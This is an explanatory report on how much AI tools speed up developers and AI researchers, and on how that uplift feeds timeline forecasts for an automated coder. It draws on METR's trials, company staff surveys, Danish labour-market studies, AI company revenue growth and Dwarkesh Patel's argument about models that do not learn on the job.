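METR began another trial in August 2025. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which write and test code with little supervision. The trial collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included slowdowns of up to 9%.

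METR considered these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three. AI saves 18.5% of the time overall, but if the developer withholds the three tasks that benefit most, the trial will measure a saving of 5%.

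METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

The first trial had some of the same problems. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant says they didn't submit tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. They also left out large, open-ended new work because it was hard to write up as a task. The participant accepted that AI might have slowed them down a few months earlier, but found it much harder to believe that the newest models would. They thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result in another three months.

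*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to adjust for the tasks and people missing from the experiment. The overall speedup in METR's data is about 6%. The reanalysis reached 20% using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure, and does not present that as a best guess. It can't estimate the effect on people who never signed up, who may be the ones AI helps most.

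METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials in which everyone does the same assigned tasks, and trials that assign each person to work either with or without AI throughout. The last design would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but might make them even less willing to join. The more AI helps, the harder it is to recruit people who will work without it, so such experiments are least reliable when uplift is high.

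### What people report

Forecasters therefore came to rely more on people's own estimates of AI's effect, even though developers in the first trial had overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

Surveys and trials can also disagree even when everyone answers correctly, because people change what they do once some tasks take less time. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and making code changes, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour, and the engineer still splits the day equally.

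| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much faster could the engineer do the old day's work? | 1.67x |
| How much more valuable is the new day's work? | 2.24x |
| How much longer would the new day's work take without AI? | 3x |

The new day produces four documents and four code changes, which would have taken 24 hours without AI, and this gives the 3x figure. But the engineer would never have written that much code by hand, so 3x exaggerates the benefit. The 2.24x figure assumes that value is the square root of documents times code changes. METR's staff use the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick. The developers in the first trial don't seem to have changed what they worked on, so their result comes closest to answering the first question, while METR suspects that people responding to company surveys are often answering the third.

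METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. On one of the value questions, the median was 1.3x for March 2025, estimated in retrospect, and 2x for March 2026. The 1.3x estimate is close to what the developers in the trial believed at that time, when the measured figure was 0.84x.

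Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views may have been more eager to respond. Seven people answered tenfold or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

The most dramatic reports came from inside Anthropic. In September 2025, staff reported a median uplift of 1.25x from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A later survey about Claude Opus 4.6, with 16 respondents, averaged 2.52x. By April 2026, Anthropic reported a geometric mean of about 4x for Claude Mythos Preview, though individual answers varied widely. The first and last surveys aren't quite comparable, because the first reported the median for people picked from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while the last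 reported the geometric mean from a poll of 130 people on the company's internal chat.

Anthropic said the 4x uplift was consistent with its own experience of the model, but estimated that overall AI progress had sped up by less than 2x. It thought that doubling the pace would take an uplift about ten times larger. Greenblatt thought a true 4x uplift was very unlikely, but by his formula it would raise the pace by about 75%, and 5.3x would be enough to double it.

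His strict definition of the speedup is how much faster a company's staff would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to be equally happy without AI. He guessed 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, and believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure nearer 1.5x than 4x. By August the AI Futures Project was citing a private estimate from him of 1.7x for all AI research labour. These are one person's judgements, and he says he has low confidence in them, but they estimate the quantity that a timeline model needs, which the surveys mostly don't.

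### Estimates from the code itself

Changes in the amount of code provide a way to check speed without relying on anyone's impression of it. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

Eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. Kwa (2026) estimated the difference with a standard formula from economics:

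research speedup = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, the overall speedup is the square root of eight, or 2.83x. The formula relies on an assumption about how well extra code can substitute for other work, but when Kwa varied it widely, the result stayed between 2.75x and 2.91x. If code substitutes easily, researchers will spend more of their time coding, so a modest increase in coding speed can explain eight times the output. If it substitutes poorly, they will spend less time coding, so their coding speed must have increased enormously, which frees a lot of time for other work.

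The larger doubt is whether a line of code is still worth as much. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines with it. Kwa took a middle figure of 1.83, which reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. When he also allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, the research speedup came to 1.84x to 2.08x. Researchers may also be writing code of little use because it has become easy and fun. His central estimate was about 2.5x, though others at METR disagreed.

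Epoch AI studied changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Three AI models estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch AI added up the estimates for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked. In the last quarter of 2025, 1% of these daily totals exceeded 24 hours. The share rose to 5.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and 8.2% in the second.

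The rise fits the arrival of much better coding agents at the end of 2025. Its size is an upper bound on the time saved, because the engineers would have built less without AI. The three models' estimates of how long the work takes also varied widely, with the highest two and a half times the lowest for the typical code change.

By mid-2026, the trials' estimates of the speedup from AI tools were probably too low, and those from staff surveys too high. Most of the remaining evidence fits a speedup of about 1.5x to 2.5x for research staff at a leading AI company, though none of that evidence is a direct measurement. The speedup for coding alone should be higher.

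### From uplift to a date

The August 2026 method of the AI Futures Project for dating the Automated Coder (AC) extrapolates uplift minus one, so the formula is:

months to AC = doubling time × log2((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x now, an uplift of 20x at AC and a doubling time of five months, which together put AC 21 months away. He treated 1.04x, from METR's second trial, as roughly a lower bound on present uplift. The table shows how the time to AC depends on the starting uplift. Its last column uses a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the project estimated from Anthropic's surveys after correcting for Mythos, which was ahead of the company's usual trend.

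| Uplift now | Basis | Months to 20x, doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | METR's second trial, new recruits | 44 | 31 |
| 1.1x | Illustration | 38 | 26 |
| 1.22x | METR's second trial, returning developers | 32 | 23 |
| 1.75x | Greenblatt, research engineering | 23 | 16 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo | 21 | 15 |
| 4x | Anthropic's staff survey | 13 | 9 |

Whether present uplift is 1.1x or 2x changes the forecast by almost a year and a half. A programmer might not notice a 1.1x uplift without timing the work, and even METR's second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, produced intervals wide enough to include both no uplift and 1.1x. By contrast, raising the threshold from 20x to 32x, the value in the project's full model, adds only three and a half months. Measuring present uplift better would therefore narrow the forecast far more than further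 argument about what an AC requires. The reverse is true for time horizons, because nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand what horizon an AC needs.

The formula is most sensitive when uplift is close to 1x, where uplift is hardest to measure. Each halving of uplift minus one delays the date by one doubling time, or five months, so a fall from 1.1x to 1.05x delays it as much as a fall from 2x to 1.5x. At 1x or below the formula gives no date, so anyone who had tried this method in July 2025 with METR's 0.84x could not have calculated one.

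Greenblatt considered uplift unusually useful for settling disagreements about timelines. He wrote that if he came to believe Anthropic's 4x figure, his median for the AC would fall from four years away to 1.3 years. Nearly all of that change would come from concluding that AI was closer to full automation than he had realised, and little from the faster progress the uplift would cause. He wanted AI companies to publish the wording of their surveys and to ask people who understood the different meanings of uplift. METR recommended asking managers as well, since they decide whether AI is worth its cost.

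Uplift minus one grew from 0.25 to 3 in the seven months between Anthropic's two surveys, doubling every two months before the correction for Mythos. The AI Futures Project argued that staff probably exaggerate, but that this affects the growth rate only if they have started to exaggerate more. Kokotajlo still chose a slower doubling time of five months, partly because he respected Lifland's and Greenblatt's sense of the pace.

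The argument works only if staff exaggerate uplift minus one by the same factor each time. In the 2025 trial, developers believed their uplift was 1.25x, but the measured figure was 0.84x, so they overstated the whole multiplier by about half. Dividing both of Anthropic's figures by that factor gives 0.84x in September 2025 and 2.7x in April 2026. Uplift would still have risen a great deal, but uplift minus one would have started below zero, so it would have no doubling time to extrapolate.

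METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic estimated how much faster the company was progressing. It implied that AI had sped up progress by about 1.7x (the match with Greenblatt's 1.7x, which refers to labour, is a coincidence). Under Greenblatt's formula, that pace requires a labour speedup of about 3.7x, much closer to the staff survey than to his own estimates from earlier in the year. But he also considered exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. An exponent of 0.7 gives a labour speedup of 2.8x and puts an AC 17 months away at Kokotajlo's doubling time, while 0.3 gives 11x and puts it less than five months away.

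## Small effects in firms, and models that do not learn on the job

If AI were close to taking over most office work, early signs should have appeared in pay, working hours or profits at the firms that used it. Researchers who looked for those signs in 2025 found very little. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought this was because AI models don't get better at a job by doing it. Others blamed slow adoption, which affects forecasts differently.

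### Chatbots in Danish workplaces

The best data came from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023, and a similar number of workers a year later. They worked in 11 occupations in which chatbots should save time, including accounting, teaching and software development. The study linked their answers to government records of monthly pay and hours up to June 2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT came out.

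Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how pay changed among chatbot users with how it changed among similar people who didn't use chatbots, so pay gaps that existed before chatbots don't affect the result. They found no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Their estimates for single occupations were less precise, and they could generally rule out only changes above 6%.

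Chatbots were already common in these jobs. Even where employers didn't encourage their use, 47% of workers had tried them at work, and encouragement raised this to 83%. But users reported saving only 2.8% of their working hours, a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Experiments in some of the same occupations had often found productivity gains above 15%. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the experimenters picked the jobs where AI helps most, and that many ordinary workers lacked the support that people in experiments get.

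Pay is a poor guide to what AI can do, because workers kept little of the benefit. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers as higher earnings. With a gain of 2.8%, that would raise pay by at most 0.2%. If chatbots had saved 15% of everyone's time and employers had passed on the same share, pay would still have risen by only about 1%. Reported time savings are more informative for a forecaster, though people can misjudge them, as METR's trial with programmers showed.

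In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) extended the pay records to December 2024 and again ruled out all but small effects, this time anything above 2%. They found more change in the work itself. About 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some workers had new duties such as checking AI output. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to affect the average.

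One possible explanation is what economists call the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a new technology first spends time and money on training and reorganisation, which produce nothing that appears in its accounts. Measured productivity can therefore stagnate or dip for several years before it rises. The Danish results fit the start of such a curve, but they would also fit a technology that never has much effect.

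The records also end before the coding agents of 2025 appeared, and comparing users with non-users can't detect a change that affects both equally, such as falling demand for a whole occupation. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, compared whole occupations instead and found that earnings had risen in those most exposed to language models. Neither study found the harm to workers that some people had predicted, and neither tested the AI systems forecasters were arguing about.

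### The claim that 95% of company pilots fail

*The GenAI Divide*, a much weaker study from Project NANDA at MIT, attracted far more attention. In it, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, described sharp falls in many technology shares that week.

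The 95% comes from the last figure in this table, which shows the share of organisations that reached each stage.

| Kind of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools built for a particular task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

Most of the 95% had never piloted a task-specific tool, so they had no pilot that could fail. Wiblin pointed out that a quarter of the organisations that tried such a tool succeeded with it. The bar for success was also fairly high: users or executives had to see a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A project that broke even, or was likely to pay off the following year, would have counted as a failure.

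The report draws on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of more than 300 public announcements. Wiblin thinks the 5% comes from the interviews alone. If so, it represents two or three organisations, and the true rate could easily be three times higher or lower. He also noted that all four authors were working on AI agents, the kind of product the report recommends, and that the report did not disclose this as a conflict of interest.

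Challapally and colleagues blamed the failures on tools that don't remember feedback or adapt to how a firm works, which agrees with Patel's diagnosis. One lawyer told them that a chatbot was excellent for first drafts but repeated the same mistakes and had to be told everything again in each session. However, the people they surveyed rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the biggest obstacle and the quality of the output as the second biggest. The survey is too small and too loosely defined to show how much of the problem came from the technology and how much from the firms, and it gives forecasters little reason to change their timelines.

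### Revenue that grew fourfold a year

Meanwhile, customers were spending much more on AI. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) rose from $5 billion at the start of 2025 to $13 billion in August.

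The project uses revenue as a separate, crude forecasting method. If $20 billion keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, it reaches $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Starting from Epoch AI's figure of $30.4 billion for the end of 2025 brings the date forward by less than four months. The date depends far more on the growth rate than on the starting level, and every earlier technology industry that grew this fast eventually slowed down.

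AI companies' revenue can grow because models do more, because more firms start buying them, or because the companies devote more of their chips to serving customers. Revenue growth is therefore better evidence that AI was useful than that it was close to replacing workers. Patel used the same figures to argue that AI was far from replacing workers. In December 2025 he wrote that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude below what they would earn if their models were as capable as human workers, since knowledge workers are paid tens of trillions of dollars a year.

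The gap is closer to three orders of magnitude, because $20 billion is a thousandth of $20 trillion. If revenue grows 4.1-fold a year, it takes about five years to increase a thousandfold. Low revenue is therefore compatible with rapid growth, and the disagreement is about how long the growth can last.

### Patel's argument about learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to use language models to help produce his show. He asked them to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, all short tasks with text as input and output, and rated their work five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and learning what his audience liked. The models did not improve in this way, so he still employed people.

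He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom is sent away after one mistake. The next student then has to play from the teacher's written instructions. No student would learn the saxophone this way, even if the instructions kept improving.

A model has difficulty learning on the job because training sets its parameters, also called weights, and these normally stay fixed until the company trains the model again. Everything specific to a session, including instructions, documents and corrections, is in the context window, the text the model uses to produce each new token. A correction there can improve the next answer, but it does not change the weights, so it is lost when the session ends.

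When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, but it began making good suggestions after he had rewritten some of them. None of what it had learned about his taste carried over to the next session. Claude Code works around the limit on its context window by compressing a long session into a summary, but Patel found that it often undid improvements they had worked out together because the summary left out the reasons for them.

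He therefore disagreed with a researcher at Anthropic, Trenton Bricken, who had said that companies could automate white-collar work within five years even if AI progress stalled. Patel thought that in such a case less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave two dates at which he would take an even bet:

- 2028 for an AI that does a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing missing receipts.
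- 2032 for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

The first date was later than Anthropic's researchers expected, partly because training is slow when an AI may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it has done such a task correctly. The second date did not make Patel a sceptic. He thought that once models could learn on the job, copies working across the economy could pool what they learned and might quickly become superintelligent.

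Patel returned to the subject in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for many practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet, which he argued would be pointless if models were about to learn such things for themselves. He described a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because every laboratory prepares slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such tasks. He argued that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each task.

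He expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but he thought human-level continual learning would take another five to ten years. That range, roughly 2031 to 2035, includes his earlier date. He expected that by 2030 AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars but would not have automated all knowledge work.

### Long contexts, stored notes and retraining

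The simplest reply is that a large enough context window may substitute for learning on the job. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued this in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. A window of a million tokens holds text that would take a person days or weeks to read, and Amodei regarded making windows longer as an engineering problem. Patel answered that windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but much less since, and that users reported worse results when they filled very long ones.

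If a job involves reading and writing 30,000 tokens a day, it would fill a million-token window in about 33 working days, and six months of experience would need a window about four times as long. That increase is conceivable, but much of what a video editor or a manager learns isn't text, and video takes far more tokens.

Another approach is to let the model keep notes. According to *Claude Code's Source Leaks, OpenAI Exits Video Generation, Gemini Adds Music Generation*, Claude Code always loads a short index of its note files and opens the files when it needs them. It can also search records of earlier sessions. This preserves information between sessions without changing the model's weights, but it only helps with lessons that the model recognised as important and put into words, which is the weakness Patel's saxophone example describes.

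Companies can also put new experience into the weights by retraining often. In his reply to Patel's essay, Kokotajlo said that companies in the *AI 2027* scenario do this weekly and then daily, with data from the model's own work, until better methods replace it. Greenblatt, in his reply, disputed that reinforcement learning is a different kind of process from human learning. He wrote that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that an AI could do the same. Today's models are worse at judging their own work and need many more examples, but he considered both differences of degree that were already shrinking.

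Greenblatt added a calculation to show how much better humans still learn than AI. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while AI companies would soon use 10²⁷ in one training run, over 3,000 times as many. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person from that much computation would immediately be vastly superhuman. He therefore expected AI research to become fully automated before models matched the best human learners.

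Kokotajlo's argument for earlier dates depends on the same order of events. In June 2025 he gave on-the-job learning a 50% chance by the end of 2028, against Patel's 2032, although they roughly agreed about when AI could do the taxes. He expected automated coding to speed up AI research so much that a discovery that looked seven years away would arrive within months of coding being automated. In December he wrote for the AI Futures Project that larger versions of existing systems might automate nearly all AI research without continual learning, by managing huge collections of files, having their weights updated regularly and quickly building new practice environments for themselves. He still named continual learning and the amount of data that models need as the two most plausible limits on current methods.

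Patel found it very implausible that an AI without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to give AI that ability, a problem people had worked on for most of a century. But AI research may suit such a system unusually well, because researchers keep their code and results on computers and can test many ideas by experiment. If so, the missing ability would delay the automation of video editing more than that of AI research.

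### Slow adoption and missing ability as model inputs

Patel called slow adoption an excuse for missing abilities, drawing on an argument from the writer Steven Byrnes. The argument is that skilled immigrants integrate into an economy quickly, so an AI with a skilled person's abilities should too. Such an AI could read all of a company's messages in minutes, and an employer would know exactly what it was getting because every copy is the same.

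Amodei gave a good reason to think some of the delay is real. Start-ups adopt Claude Code many months before large companies do, though both can buy the same product, so the difference must come from the customers. In a large firm, lawyers and security staff have to approve the tool, and executives have to explain the cost and plan its rollout to thousands of developers. But a delay of many months for coding tools doesn't explain why AI does so little of most other work, so Patel's explanation could still account for much of that.

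Deployment lag hardly affects when the Automated Coder arrives, because an AI company would use it itself, but it directly delays milestones such as AI earning trillions of dollars or doing most office work. Amodei thought AI might earn trillions one or two years after it reached the level of Nobel Prize winners, or at a stretch five.

The pace of adoption can also affect AI's abilities by changing how much companies invest. Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, after growing roughly tenfold in each of the previous two years. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But Anthropic has to order data centres a year or two ahead, and Amodei said that if he bought enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue and only $800 billion arrived, the company would go bankrupt. He therefore buys less than he would if he were sure that customers would adopt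 AI at once, so the company's compute grows more slowly.

The table applies these possibilities to the worked example, in which AI reaches a one-month time horizon in four years. It assumes firms take two years to adopt the AI unless a row gives another figure. The compute rows start from METR's rough guess that compute grows 2.6-fold and software efficiency fivefold each year.

| What the evidence might mean | Years until AI has the ability | Years until firms widely use it |
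|---|---|---|
| Base case | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Firms take five years to adopt it | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Weak sales cut compute growth to twofold a year | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| The same, with software progress slowing in proportion | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Without on-the-job learning, AI needs a horizon ten times longer | 5.6 | 7.6 |

The last row raises the threshold to account for the lack of continual learning. This is reasonable if a more capable model can compensate with notes and long contexts. The increase overlaps with any that a forecaster has already made for poor results on real work, since those results may be partly due to models being unable to learn a client's preferences.

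If no amount of extra ability can make up for a model's inability to learn on the job, the forecast has to include a discovery whose date nobody can extrapolate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that ordinary progress produces a capable enough AI by 2032 and, like Patel, a 50% chance that models can learn on the job by then. If the milestone needs both and they are independent, its probability falls from 70% to 35%. If the forecaster thinks there is only a 40% chance that on-the-job learning is necessary, the probability is 56%. Kokotajlo would reject the independence assumption, because he expects ordinary progress to bring about the discovery.

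### Useful agents without continual learning

Events over the next few months tested part of Patel's argument. Programmers began handing substantial projects to Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, and Wiblin could see no progress on continual learning that would explain it. He thought that improved models were making fewer mistakes at each step of a long task. Raising an agent's accuracy at each step from 99% to 99.9% raises its chance of completing a 100-step task from 37% to 90%.

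Greenblatt was surprised as well. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% time horizon of years or decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He expected a much lower 90% horizon on these tasks, of hours or days.

This is strong evidence that AI can do valuable work without learning on the job, at least in programming. Amodei said in February that unfamiliarity with a company's code was not one of the main complaints about Claude Code. Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the code serves as a memory that the model can read at the start of each session, and few other jobs have anything like it. By then he rated models at about seven out of ten for finding clips, up from five in June, and was still paying people to do it. Amodei guessed that in one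 to three years an AI would match an editor with six months' experience, so neither has yet been proved wrong about that job.

Revenue grew faster than almost anyone had forecast. According to Wiblin, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing eightfold a year in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic's alone had reached an annualised $47 billion by May. He reported that the two were on track to pass $200 billion by the end of the year, which Patel had expected AI companies to reach by about 2030. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains why one would naturally have expected growth to slow instead, from threefold a year to twofold and then to 50%, as the companies became large and their products matured.

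According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold a year since each company first reported $1 billion. At those rates, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI around the middle of 2026.

Kokotajlo's test for moving his dates earlier was whether revenue would grow fourfold in 2026. Fourfold growth from Epoch AI's end-of-2025 figure would bring revenue to about $122 billion. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for $200 billion, well above that level.

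Spending on compute has also grown fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The obstacles to adoption in ordinary firms haven't yet reduced the money going into AI development.

### Jobs and productivity

Evidence from the wider economy is much harder to interpret. Humlum and Vestergaard cite research by Yotzov and colleagues (2026), who found that firms had widely adopted generative AI but saw little effect on employment or revenue per worker. American researchers had earlier found a sharp fall in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern in Denmark, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not cause it. Employment of young workers changed no differently at those firms than at others, even where the firms also provided their own chatbots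 and training. The comparison doesn't rule out that firms without chatbots held back from hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.
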